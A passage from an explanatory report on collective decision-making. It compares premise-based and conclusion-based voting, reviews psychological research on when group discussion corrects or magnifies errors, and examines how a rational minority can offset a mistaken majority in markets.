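In the second row, for example, the premise-based procedure reaches the wrong conclusion only if a majority correctly approves the candidate where she is strong and another majority mistakenly approves her where she is weak. For the conclusion-based procedure, the figure in the last column replaces competence in Condorcet's formula.

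A group is right for the right reasons if it reaches the correct conclusion without a mistake about either premise. Under the premise-based procedure, this takes a majority that is right about teaching and a majority that is right about research, but they need not be the same people. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) require a single majority whose members are each right about both. Any group that passes the second test also passes the first, but not the other way round. The premise-based procedure is therefore more likely to make a group right for the right reasons, as they also conclude in *Democratic answers to complex questions*.

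If any reason will do, the answer depends on the group. With a competence of 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Members | Procedure | Right for the right reasons | Right for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Premise-based | 42% | 71% |
| 3 | Conclusion-based | 30% | 73% |
| 101 | Premise-based | 96% | 98% |
| 101 | Conclusion-based | 0.2% | 75% |

The conclusion-based procedure is slightly more accurate in the committee of three because it leads to rejection more often. Whenever a majority wants to give the candidate tenure, that same majority approves both her teaching and her research, so the premise-based procedure also results in tenure. But a majority can accept each premise without a majority accepting the conclusion, as in the example of the three judges. The premise-based procedure is therefore at least as accurate when both premises are true, and the conclusion-based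 one is at least as accurate when either is false. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, proved that the order reverses for decisions that need only one of several premises to be true.

Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are seldom true. In a large group, its tendency to reject candidates becomes a serious fault. A member with a competence of 0.6 recognizes a candidate who is good at both only 36 per cent of the time, so a large committee will almost certainly reject such a candidate. List (2002) shows in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* that this happens whenever competence is between 0.5 and about 0.707, the square root of one half.

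The result for three members also depends on how many candidates deserve tenure. With *q* = 0.5, three-quarters of them don't, which favours the more cautious procedure. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, instead gave equal weight to two error rates: how often a procedure rejects when both premises are true, and how often it accepts when only one is. On this measure the premise-based procedure does better for every odd group size and every competence above one half. It can do worse if a false acceptance counts more than a false rejection. For three members with a competence of 0.6, the conclusion-based procedure is better once a false acceptance counts more than one and a half times as much.

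### When members are usually wrong

These comparisons mostly concern members who are right more often than not. The next example, calculated for this report from Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas, concerns a committee of 101 independent members, each with a competence of only 0.4 on each premise.

Suppose the candidate is good at neither teaching nor research. Each member wrongly approves her teaching with probability 0.6 and her research with the same probability, and so approves both with probability 0.36 and rejects her with probability 0.64. If the committee votes directly on tenure, it will almost certainly turn her down, which is correct. If it votes on the premises, separate majorities will probably approve her teaching and her research, and she will get tenure.

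| Candidate is good at | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.04% | almost never |
| Only one | 98% | almost always |
| Neither | 4% | 99.8% |

The middle row shows the harbour case. A majority will most likely judge the candidate to be good at what she is bad at and bad at what she is good at, and the group then rejects her under both procedures.

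The conclusion-based procedure scores well in the last two rows because the committee rejects nearly every candidate, good or bad. A rule that refused everyone without a vote would do just as well. If each premise is true half the time, only a quarter of candidates deserve tenure, so refusing everyone is right 75 per cent of the time. If each is true 90 per cent of the time, 81 per cent deserve tenure and the committee is right only 19 per cent of the time.

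Voting on the conclusion also fails to protect the committee if its members are wrong often enough. With a competence of 0.25, each member approves a candidate who is good at neither with probability 0.75², or about 0.56, and the committee gives her tenure about 90 per cent of the time. A large group is more likely to approve her than reject her when competence is below about 0.293.

The protection depends even more on each member's two errors being independent. Suppose the members who overrate the candidate's teaching also overrate her research, perhaps because they like her. Each member then rejects her with probability 0.4 instead of 0.64. As List points out, the two procedures always agree when each member is either right about both premises or wrong about both. Here both procedures are right only about 2 per cent of the time. A group misled by one prejudice or one bad report is more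 likely to make linked errors like these than errors that cancel out.

### Fairer comparisons and compromise rules

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for voting on premises, provided that members are better than chance. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, studied a family of distance-based rules in which a number *t* sets the weight of members' views on the conclusion. The premise-based procedure gives them none, and the conclusion-based procedure is the limit as *t* grows without bound. When both premises are true, a very large group accepts the conclusion if

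(2*p* − 1) + *t*(2*p*² − 1) > 0

The first term is the expected margin in favour of each premise. The second is the weighted margin in favour of the conclusion, which is negative when *p* is below 0.707. The required competence is therefore 0.5 when *t* is 0 and about 0.618 when the conclusion counts as much as each premise. A large committee with a competence of 0.65 would recognize a good candidate under either rule, but not if it voted only on tenure.

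Dietrich and List extend Condorcet's theorem to groups that judge several connected questions. If members are independent, equally competent, and better than chance on every question, a very large group is almost certain to answer every question correctly. Its answers will then be consistent, because the true answers are consistent. But the conclusion is one of the questions, so members must be better than chance on it too, and a member who has a 0.6 probability of judging each premise correctly is worse than chance at recognizing that both are true. Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions "very unrealistic".

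Hartmann and Sprenger object that Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison of how often each procedure is right for the right reasons was too favourable to the premise-based procedure. Bovens and Rabinowicz counted the conclusion-based procedure as failing whenever no complete view of the premises, such as "good at teaching but not at research", had the support of more than half the members. Hartmann and Sprenger instead let the group adopt the most popular complete view. For three members with a competence of 0.6, with the first member's view breaking ties, this method is right about both premises 39 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent in the original comparison and close to the premise-based procedure's 42 per cent.

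Hartmann and Sprenger proved that, when members' competence is above one half, the premise-based procedure is more likely to get every premise right than any other unbiased procedure, meaning one that treats each premise and its negation alike. This holds for any group size and any probability that the premises are true. They add that the procedure does worse than choosing the most popular view if members are "severely biased against the truth". With three members and a competence of 0.4, it gets both premises right 12 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the most popular view. Voting on each premise makes the best use of members' judgments, which is a disadvantage when those judgments are more often wrong than right.

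### Strategic voters

All these results assume that members vote for what they believe. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, assume instead that members all want the correct decision and will vote against their own evidence if that makes the correct decision more likely. They prove that whatever such a group can achieve in equilibrium by voting on the conclusion, it can also achieve by voting on the premises, because members who would have voted yes can approve a combination of premises that leads to yes, and the others can approve one that leads to no. Voting on premises can also do strictly better in a small group, but in a large one the advantage almost always disappears.

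This differs from the results for sincere voters because strategic voters can correct for the bias towards "no" in a vote on the conclusion. For example, members of a very large tenure committee with a competence of 0.6 might vote yes whenever they approve of both the candidate's teaching and her research, and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. A candidate who is good at both then gets about 55 per cent of the votes, one who is good at only one gets 47 per cent, and one who is good at neither gets 41 per cent, so the majority is right in every case.

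Few committees are likely to vote this way. Members would have to work out how often to vote against their own opinion, and the experiments that Morton and colleagues cite suggest that most people vote sincerely. De Clippel and Eliaz also assume that voters know how reliable their evidence is. Members of a mistaken majority don't know this, so voting this way would not lead them to the right conclusion.

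Another approach is to set the number of votes each premise needs to pass at a level that makes honest voting the best strategy. Irem Bozbay, Franz Dietrich and Hans Peters worked out when this is possible. De Clippel and Eliaz object that whoever sets these thresholds would need to know exactly how reliable the members' evidence is, and would have to change the thresholds for each new kind of case.

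### Members who judge only some of the premises

Group members may not have time to judge every premise, and may judge less accurately if they try. In an example from Terzopoulou and Endriss's *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, three professors have one day to decide whether a job applicant's two papers are both excellent. The first professor reads only paper 1 and approves it. The other two read both papers, reject paper 1 and approve paper 2.

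If everyone is better than chance and reports honestly, the best rule is still to settle each premise and deduce the conclusion, but with each judgment weighted by log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the probability that it is correct. Suppose professors are right 80 per cent of the time when they read one paper and 60 per cent when they read two. The first professor, who read only paper 1, has a weight of log 4, while the other two, who read both papers, have log 1.5 each, or log 2.25 together. The first professor outvotes them on paper 1, and the applicant gets the job. If professors who read only one paper were right less than about 69 per cent of the time, the other two would prevail.

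A group can also choose who reads what. Terzopoulou and Endriss consider a group of three whose members are each right 60 per cent of the time when they read both papers. They calculate that two members should read one paper each, and the third should read both, if reading only one raises the two members' accuracy above 64.8 per cent.

Members who want the correct answer have no reason to lie under this rule. But if members can choose how many judgments to report, one who mainly wants her own view to prevail may hide one of her two judgments so that the other gets the higher weight. The rule can also make matters worse when a specialist has been misled, because it gives her error more weight than a colleague's.

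### Is a right conclusion enough?

In a one-off decision, the conclusion may be all that matters. Hartmann and Sprenger accept this in the harbour case, where the council avoids a harmful project whether or not it understands why the project is harmful. But they give two kinds of case in which the reasons also matter. An unsuitable job applicant rejected for a false reason can contest the decision, and a court may have to reopen a case it decided correctly on bad grounds. Wrong reasons can also damage people's reputations. A referee who rejects a weak paper because of an error it doesn't contain may lose the editor's trust.

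A harder question is whether a group that is right for the wrong reasons *knows* that its conclusion is true. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that reliabilism defines knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable method. On that view, a small committee might sometimes gain more knowledge by voting on the conclusion. This defence is weak for the committee of 101, whose method is reliable only where most candidates are bad. Hartmann and Sprenger draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The committee fails this test because it would have turned the candidate down even if she had been excellent.

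Giving reasons also exposes them to criticism. Philip Pettit argues that citizens should be able to contest a public decision by questioning the grounds for it, which is easier if the group has voted on them. In the example of 101 members, where the majority is mistaken, voting on the premises makes the committee far more likely to give tenure to someone who is good at neither teaching nor research. But it also produces a public statement that her teaching is good, which her students could dispute. Voting only on tenure gives the right result but hides the members' errors.

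Hidden errors can do harm later, when the group uses the same beliefs to decide something else. Suppose someone asks the city council for permission to dredge a channel through the marine reserve, and the only condition is that the reserve must not be harmed. The three councillors who thought the harbour would not harm the reserve think the same of the channel, so the council approves it by three votes to two.

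## Whether discussion corrects or magnifies members' errors

The three councillors who think the marine reserve is safe might change their minds if the other two explained why it isn't, or they might persuade the other two instead. Most juries and committees talk before they decide, so their accuracy depends partly on who gives way to whom. Psychologists study this by asking people for their opinions separately, bringing them together, and comparing each group's decision with its members' initial opinions.

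### Social decision schemes

In 1973 the American psychologist James Davis proposed a way to describe the effect of a discussion without recording what anyone said. His social decision scheme is a table that gives the probability of each group decision for every initial split of members' opinions. If groups form at random, the binomial formula gives the probability of each split. Multiplying the two probabilities for each split and adding the products gives the chance that a group will reach a particular decision.

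Suppose 30 per cent of people know the right answer to a question, the other 70 per cent all believe the same wrong one, and people form groups of five at random. Five different schemes give a group these chances of deciding correctly:

| Members right at the start | Chance of this split | Proportionality | Majority-wins | Equiprobability | Truth needs two supporters | Truth needs one supporter |
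|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 40% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 60% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **All groups** | | **30%** | **16%** | **42%** | **47%** | **83%** |

Under proportionality, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the group, as if the group adopted the opinion of one member chosen at random. This makes groups exactly as accurate as individuals. Kerr and colleagues knew of no study in which groups strictly followed this scheme, but it is a useful baseline.

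Majority-wins cuts accuracy to 16 per cent because most groups contain a majority that is wrong. Equiprobability gives every answer with at least one supporter the same chance of being chosen. A group might behave like this if its members don't much care about the question or want above all to stay on good terms. The last two schemes, truth-supported-wins and truth-wins, favour the correct answer.

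As in Condorcet's theorem, majority-wins strengthens whatever tendency members already have towards the right or wrong answer. Equiprobability moves the group's chance of being right closer to even. If 70 per cent of people knew the answer instead of 30, equiprobability groups would be right only 58 per cent of the time.

Kerr and colleagues used these schemes to compare the biases of individuals and groups. They had found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two directly, covering 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had only one study each. Discussion most often made the bias worse, but it reduced the bias in many cases and left it unchanged in others. The calculations help explain the mixed results, since groups can be more or less biased than their members depending on the scheme they follow and how common the bias is. Enlarging the group usually widens the gap between group and individual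 bias without changing its direction.

### How majorities change a bias

Some version of a majority-wins rule has more experimental support than any other decision scheme. In mock criminal trials, for example, an initial two-thirds majority nearly always prevails.

Suppose press coverage that jurors should ignore raises the share of them who would convict from 45 to 55 per cent. If juries of eleven follow a simple majority, their conviction rate rises from about 37 to 63 per cent, so a bias of 10 percentage points among jurors becomes one of about 27 points among juries. But if the evidence is weak and the coverage raises the share from 5 to 15 per cent, hardly any jury convicts in either case, and the bias among juries is only about 0.3 points.

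In an experiment that Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller published in 1978, people watched a re-enacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before discussion, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, this bias had disappeared. Kaplan's explanation was that jurors know a lawyer's manners are irrelevant, so they discuss the evidence instead.

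Kerr and colleagues point out that a majority-wins rule predicts the same result without any improvement in the jurors' reasoning. The evidence in the trial was either clearly strong or clearly weak, so most jurors already leaned the same way. Discussion pushed their ratings of guilt further in that direction, so the lawyer's manner could have little effect. A fairer test of Kaplan's explanation would use a case that divides jurors evenly, where the majority effect should magnify the bias.

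### When the truth can win

A member who knows the answer can bring round a group that doesn't, but only if the others can see that the answer is correct. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) called such an answer demonstrable and gave four conditions for it:

- The members share a system of ideas for judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic.
- They have enough information between them to find the correct answer.
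- Members who don't know the answer can recognize it when someone proposes it.
- Those who know it have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

Suppose a laboratory finds no lead in the water leaving the treatment works but plenty at the taps. An engineer on the water committee could use these results to show the other members that the river is not the source, provided they trust the laboratory, follow the argument and let the engineer finish. No such demonstration can settle whether the town should spend its money on clean water or on a new school.

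When a problem meets all four conditions, one correct member may be enough for the group to reach the right answer. When it meets them only partly, the correct member may need an ally. Without a shared way to judge the answers, the group tends to adopt the majority's answer.

The best-known evidence that a correct answer can prevail in discussion comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must name the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4.

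In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70 to 80 per cent of participants solved a puzzle when they discussed it in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that only 10 to 20 per cent of similar participants solve it alone. If every group with at least one such solver succeeded, and no others did, 41 to 67 per cent of groups of five would succeed. The observed rate is higher, which suggests that some groups worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

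In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the Wason task and estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Their six studies included American, Indian and Japanese participants, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much discussion improves performance, even after learning the correct answer or solving the puzzle in a group. A chair who makes the same mistake may call a vote too soon.

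### Argument and confidence

A member who knows the answer may persuade the group with a good argument or by sounding confident. Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

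After answering each problem, the students read one argument from an earlier participant. The researchers transcribed the arguments and chose ones without phrases such as "it's obvious", so the readers couldn't tell how confident the speaker was. Students with the wrong answer who read an argument for the right one changed their minds 45 per cent of the time. None of those who had the right answer switched to the wrong one.

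In further experiments, the least confident people were as likely to change their minds as the most confident. When adults and ten-year-olds discussed problems in groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved new problems of the same kind on their own, which they could hardly have done if they had only deferred to a confident speaker.

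People seem to learn less from advice given without reasons. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, describe an experiment in which people solved probability problems with the help of two advisers. Those who received two correct answers did better on that problem, but only those who also received the reasoning behind the answers did better on the next one.

Confidence played a larger role in other studies. In a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems together. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found in 2013 that the only person with the right answer sometimes kept quiet for lack of confidence.

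Trouche and colleagues reply that some of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which people can answer correctly by guessing. Someone who guessed has no argument to offer and good reason to be unsure. The reply is convincing on that point, but a member who understands the problem and says nothing helps the group no more than one who guessed.

Members must also hear the argument for an answer, not just the answer. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, reports an experiment in which the correct but surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. This may be why the students in Morton and colleagues' study did so badly on misleading questions when they saw earlier voters' answers but not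 the reasons for them.

### How often correct members prevail

Discussion favours the correct answer less strongly on many other questions. In a 1938 study by the American psychologist Robert Thorndike, people answered questions alone and then in groups. According to the textbook chapter *Group deliberation*, groups were correct 79 per cent of the time when most members had been right and 44 per cent when most had been wrong. Most members had been right in about 62 cases out of 100. Discussion therefore spoiled about 13 answers that a majority vote would have got right and corrected about 17 that the vote would have got wrong. This raised the share of correct answers only from 62 to 66 per cent, although discussion had changed nearly a third of the outcomes.

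A recent experiment suggests that groups don't always settle on the correct answer, even in logic problems. Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, asked 115 students in Argentina whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. The students answered alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. Average accuracy rose from 71 per cent to 78 per cent in groups, and was 76 per cent when the students worked alone again.

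Massolo and Traversi concluded that truth-wins fitted the group answers best, matching 79 per cent of them, compared with 69 per cent for majority-wins. But when only one member had been right at the start, the group reached the right answer only 27 per cent of the time, whereas under truth-wins it should always have done so. Groups did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They judged these correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for individuals, though a difference of that size could be chance. When all the members find a conclusion plausible, they have little reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

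In a second study, 111 students judged arguments of the same logical forms about abortion. Accuracy rose from 67 to 77 per cent, and majority-wins now described the correct group answers better than truth-wins. The researchers suggest that members may have defended their side instead of the logic. That is possible, but a lone correct member prevailed in seven of 17 cases, a higher rate than in the first study, and 92 per cent of the students favoured abortion rights. Discussion did seem to reduce accuracy on one type of argument. When an invalid argument supported a conclusion that the students opposed, they rejected it 77 per cent of the time alone but only 65 per cent of the time in groups.

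Both studies used the same eight arguments in all three rounds, and neither had a comparison group that worked alone throughout. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a second try.

### When a shared standard makes error win

Laughlin and Ellis's conditions require the members to agree on how to recognize a correct answer, but they may agree on a wrong standard. Kerr and colleagues put "correct" in quotation marks for this reason. Galileo could show that moons revolved around Jupiter, but his inquisitors took it as settled that everything revolved around the earth, so by their standard he was mistaken.

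The laboratory's switched labels could have the same effect on the water committee, because the test results seem to show that the lead comes from the river. A single member who blames the river could cite those results, and members who blame the pipes would be unable to rebut them. Discussion would then spread the error in the same way that it normally spreads the truth. If a wrong answer needed only one supporter to win, a group of five would be right only when all five members were right at the start. If 70 per cent of people knew the answer, that would happen 17 per cent of the time.

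Scott Tindale and colleagues observed a milder version of this in 1990. They gave groups of four problems that tempt people into the conjunction error, which is to judge two things together more likely than one of them alone. Nobody should think it more likely that a town has old pipes and a polluted river than that it has old pipes, since every town with both has old pipes. The groups' results were as follows:

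| Members who avoided the error alone | Number of cases | Groups that avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 63% |
| 3 | 65 | 42% |
| 2 | 166 | 31% |
| 1 | 189 | 27% |
| 0 | 131 | 10% |

Three members who were wrong prevailed over one who was right 73 per cent of the time, but three who were right prevailed over one who was wrong only 42 per cent of the time. Members probably shared a habit of judging likelihood by how coherent a story seems, which made the wrong answer easier to defend. Overall, individuals avoided the error about 34 per cent of the time and groups about 27 per cent. If the majority had always won and ties had split evenly, groups would have avoided it about 29 per cent of the time, so the evidence that the wrong answer had an advantage comes from the results of the separate splits rather than from the groups' lower overall score.

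A shared standard can also favour caution. In mock criminal trials, juries that begin evenly divided acquit about four times as often as they convict. Tindale and Winget report that this happens only when jurors are told to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The instruction helps jurors who favour acquittal because they can win with a single unanswered doubt.

Jurors may not apply the same standard to every defendant. In a 1990 experiment with four-person mock juries, some juries started out evenly divided. All four of those judging a good-looking defendant acquitted, but only three of the ten judging an unattractive one did. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. If the pattern is real, a defendant's looks affect which arguments succeed during discussion as well as what jurors think beforehand.

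### Hawkish biases

People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average result, but they tend to gamble when the choice is between losses. In a 1987 experiment by Timothy McGuire and colleagues, this tendency was weak in individuals and strong in groups of three that met face to face. A lone member who wanted the sure gain prevailed in five of six groups, and a lone member who wanted to gamble over losses prevailed in six of eight. The pattern disappeared when groups communicated by computer, perhaps because members found it harder to argue. With so few groups, chance could also explain much of it.

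Later work with much larger samples found no such magnification. For *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran three experiments, each on a bias that could make a government more likely to choose conflict: the preference for gambling when facing losses, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, and the tendency to assume that an adversary's harmful act was deliberate. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals. More diverse groups did no better.

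Equal bias is compatible with members changing their minds, since discussion could have corrected some and misled as many others, as it nearly did in Thorndike's study. Still, the result weakens the hope that a cabinet will correct a president's misjudgments simply by talking them over. It also fits Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, because a minister who doubts that an attack was deliberate can seldom prove during the meeting that it wasn't, and colleagues may share the assumption that it was.

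### Information that never comes up

Discussion should help most when members know different things, yet groups often spend their time on what everyone already knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with a design called the hidden profile, in which the best option looks worse to each member than it would if members pooled their information.

Suppose the five members of the water committee all know the same three advantages of the filter. New pipes have five equally important advantages, but each member knows only one of them, a different one in each case. All five members therefore start out mistaken in favoring the filter, but none is irrational, because each knows three advantages of the filter and only one of the pipes.

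In one experiment, groups chose a president for a student government. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share favoured a weaker candidate, groups rarely chose the best one, although their members together still had all the information.

Shared facts come up more often partly because more members can mention them. If each member mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, a fact that all five know comes up 83 per cent of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same as for truth-wins, but here the effect harms the group. Members also treat a fact as more reliable when others already know it, and think better of people who mention such facts. If they see the discussion as a negotiation over whose choice will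 win, they may not volunteer facts that weaken their case.

Psychologists have replicated the basic result many times and tested several remedies. Groups share more facts when members keep a written record of them, know who is responsible for which subject, and exchange information before anyone states a preference. It also helps if they treat the task as solving a problem rather than reaching an agreement. Before asking how anyone intends to vote, the chair of the water committee could ask each member for one fact that nobody has mentioned.

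Hidden profiles may be less common in ordinary life than in laboratories. Tindale and Winget argue that when people have learned about a subject separately, what they all know is probably more reliable than what only one of them believes. A group is therefore often right to give shared information more weight. Doing so is most harmful when the facts that members hold individually all support one conclusion and the shared facts support another.

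### Like-minded groups

When most members of a group already lean the same way, discussion tends to move them further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization, and it can happen without anyone offering a new argument. Suppose the committee's five members think that 30, 70, 80, 80 and 90 per cent of the lead comes from the river, an average of 70. If the group settles on the middle opinion, as groups often do when they have to agree on a number, its answer is 80, and the member who said 30 has lost most of their influence. If the opinions were spread evenly around 70, the middle opinion would also be 70 and the group would not move.

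Arguments can push a group further towards the view most members already hold. Four members who blame the river can probably think of more reasons for their view than one member can think of against it, so the four hear mostly support for what they already believe. Like-minded groups also look for such support. In a 2000 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, the more members had chosen the same option before a discussion, the more strongly the group preferred to read information supporting that option.

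Polarization helps a group whose members lean towards the truth and harms one whose members lean away from it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion improves reasoning when members share an interest in the outcome but disagree. Recruiting people with different backgrounds does not ensure disagreement. Five people of different ages and professions who read the same mislabelled laboratory report may still agree that the lead comes from the river. This may be why the diverse groups in Kertzer and colleagues' experiments did no better.

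## When a rational minority can determine the outcome

A minority of committee members who know the truth will lose the vote unless they persuade enough of the others. Many group outcomes, such as prices, traffic jams and bank failures, result instead from people acting separately and responding to one another. In these cases, a well-informed minority can sometimes offset everyone else's mistakes.

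Suppose 1,000 people drive to work by one of two roads, which are equally fast when each carries 500 cars. Four hundred drivers wrongly believe the bridge road is closed, so they take the valley road. The other 600 know the bridge is open. If 100 of them take the valley road and 500 take the bridge, traffic is the same as if nobody had been mistaken. If 600 drivers hold the false belief, the other 400 should all take the bridge. The split is then 600 to 400, which is not ideal but much better than the 800 to 200 that would result if the informed drivers divided evenly between the roads. If the drivers instead voted on whether the bridge was open, the 600 who were mistaken would win.

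### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists call the drivers' choices strategic substitutes, because when others do more of something, each person gains by doing less of it. The opposite case is strategic complements, as with Bénabou's business partners, who ignored bad news because the others did. Withdrawals in a bank run are also complements. If 600 of a bank's 1,000 depositors wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money, the bank may fail, so the 400 who know it was sound should withdraw too.

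Firms can face either situation. The economists Fehr and Tyran (2005) point out in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that a firm often gains by cutting its price when its rivals cut theirs. A firm typically gains by producing less when its rivals produce more.

*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) examines what happens when some people are better than others at predicting what everyone will do. Suppose the naive members of a group expect others to behave as they did last time, while the sophisticated members correctly predict everyone's behaviour, including that of the naive. When conditions change, the naive respond as if others' behaviour had stayed the same. The sophisticated do best to follow them part of the way under strategic complements, which amplifies the mistake's effect, and to move in the opposite direction under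 strategic substitutes, which reduces it. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) concludes that naive agents have a disproportionate effect on the economy when actions are complements.

A simple linear model shows how large the difference can be. It is the author's illustration and does not come from Haltiwanger and Waldman. Each rational agent chooses the action *a* + *bA*, where *A* is the average action of the whole group. Actions are complements if *b* is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If everyone were rational, the average would settle at the equilibrium *A*\* = *a*/(1 − *b*). Now suppose a share *s* of the agents keeps to an old action *x*. The average is then

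*A* = *sx* + (1 − *s*)(*a* + *bA*)

Solving for *A* and subtracting the equilibrium gives

*A* − *A*\* = [*s* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*b*)] × (*x* − *A*\*)

The fraction in square brackets is the part of the old gap that remains after the rational agents have responded:

| Share that keeps to the old action | Complements (*b* = 0.9) | No interaction (*b* = 0) | Substitutes (*b* = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
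| 25% | 77% | 25% | 15% |
| 75% | 97% | 75% | 61% |

Suppose shops have been charging €20 for a product, and the price would fall to €10 if all of them adjusted to a change in costs. With *b* at 0.9, if a quarter of the shops stay at €20, the rational ones charge about €16.90 and the average is about €17.70. The rational shops know that €10 would be the equilibrium price if everyone adjusted, but they would lose money by charging it now. With substitutes, suppose farms should each cut production from 20 tonnes to 10. If a quarter of them stay at 20 tonnes, the rest cut to about 8.7, and the average falls to about 11.5.

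A mistaken majority still matters a great deal in the last column. When three-quarters of the farms keep producing 20 tonnes, the others cut to about 4.5 tonnes, but the average is still about 16. The rational minority would have more influence if it responded more strongly. With *b* at −9, only 23 per cent of the gap would remain. But people can't always respond so strongly, and sometimes they can't offset the majority's actions at all. Xhosa people who doubted the prophecy behind the cattle-killing of 1856–57 could keep their own herds but could not replace everyone else's.

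Random errors can also change this kind of outcome, even though they tend to cancel out in a large vote. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, found that a group whose expectations are right only on average typically reaches a different equilibrium from a group whose members each have correct expectations. Suppose six farmers each plant a crop if they expect it to sell for more than €8. The price will be €10 if all six plant and €12 if only three do. If everyone expects €10, all six plant and they are right. But if three expect €7 and three expect €17, only three plant. The price is then €12, which is the average of their expectations, although none of them predicted it.

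### Experiments on price setting

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) compares complements with substitutes in a pricing game, which 76 students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose a price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three. Payoffs depended on the player's own price and that average. In ten groups prices were complements, and in the other nine they were substitutes. In both versions, a prediction error of a given size reduced a player's payoff by the same amount.

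After 15 rounds, the experimenters halved the amount of money in the game, announced the change, and handed out new payoff tables. The average equilibrium price fell from 25 to 12.5, but players who moved to the new equilibrium would earn as much in real terms as before. Players had several minutes to study the tables, so a fully rational group would have adjusted at once.

Fehr and Tyran expected anchoring and money illusion to slow some players down. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a familiar number and adjust too little. Money illusion is the habit of judging an amount of money by its face value instead of by what it can buy. A player with either tendency may expect the old prices to continue.

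Fehr and Tyran calculated how long prices would take to adjust if some players always expected the last round's average to continue. With four such players, it would take 12 rounds in either version. If one of the four were fully rational, the time would fall to 2 rounds under substitutes but only to 11 under complements. Under substitutes, the rational player offsets the others' prices, which brings the average near the new equilibrium. The other three then expect roughly the right price in the next round.

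The students' behaviour differed at least as sharply:

| After the change | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Players who chose their equilibrium price in the first round | 23% | 67% |
| Average price in the first round, compared with equilibrium | 6.6 too high | 1.2 too low |
| Players who chose their equilibrium price in the third round | 28% | 92% |
| Rounds in which the average differed from equilibrium by more than chance would explain | 8 | 0 |

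Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument predicts the direction of this result but not all of its details. If some players under substitutes had been naive, the rational ones should have moved away from the equilibrium price to offset them. Instead, two-thirds of all players chose that price immediately. Fewer players also seem to have been naive under substitutes. Fehr and Tyran report that 49 per cent formed rational expectations after the change, compared with 26 per cent under complements.

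Their explanation is that the same naive belief leads to a much larger error under substitutes. Suppose all four players expect the old prices to continue. Under complements they respond with fairly high prices, so the others' average is only about 2 lower than each expected. Under substitutes they respond to the high prices they expect by charging close to the minimum, so the average is 22 to 24 lower than expected. The larger mistake costs more and is easier to notice, so more people avoid it.

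This makes the experiment weak evidence that a rational minority can overcome a mistaken majority, because most players under substitutes were not mistaken. It is better evidence that the way people's actions affect each other can change how many of them make mistakes.

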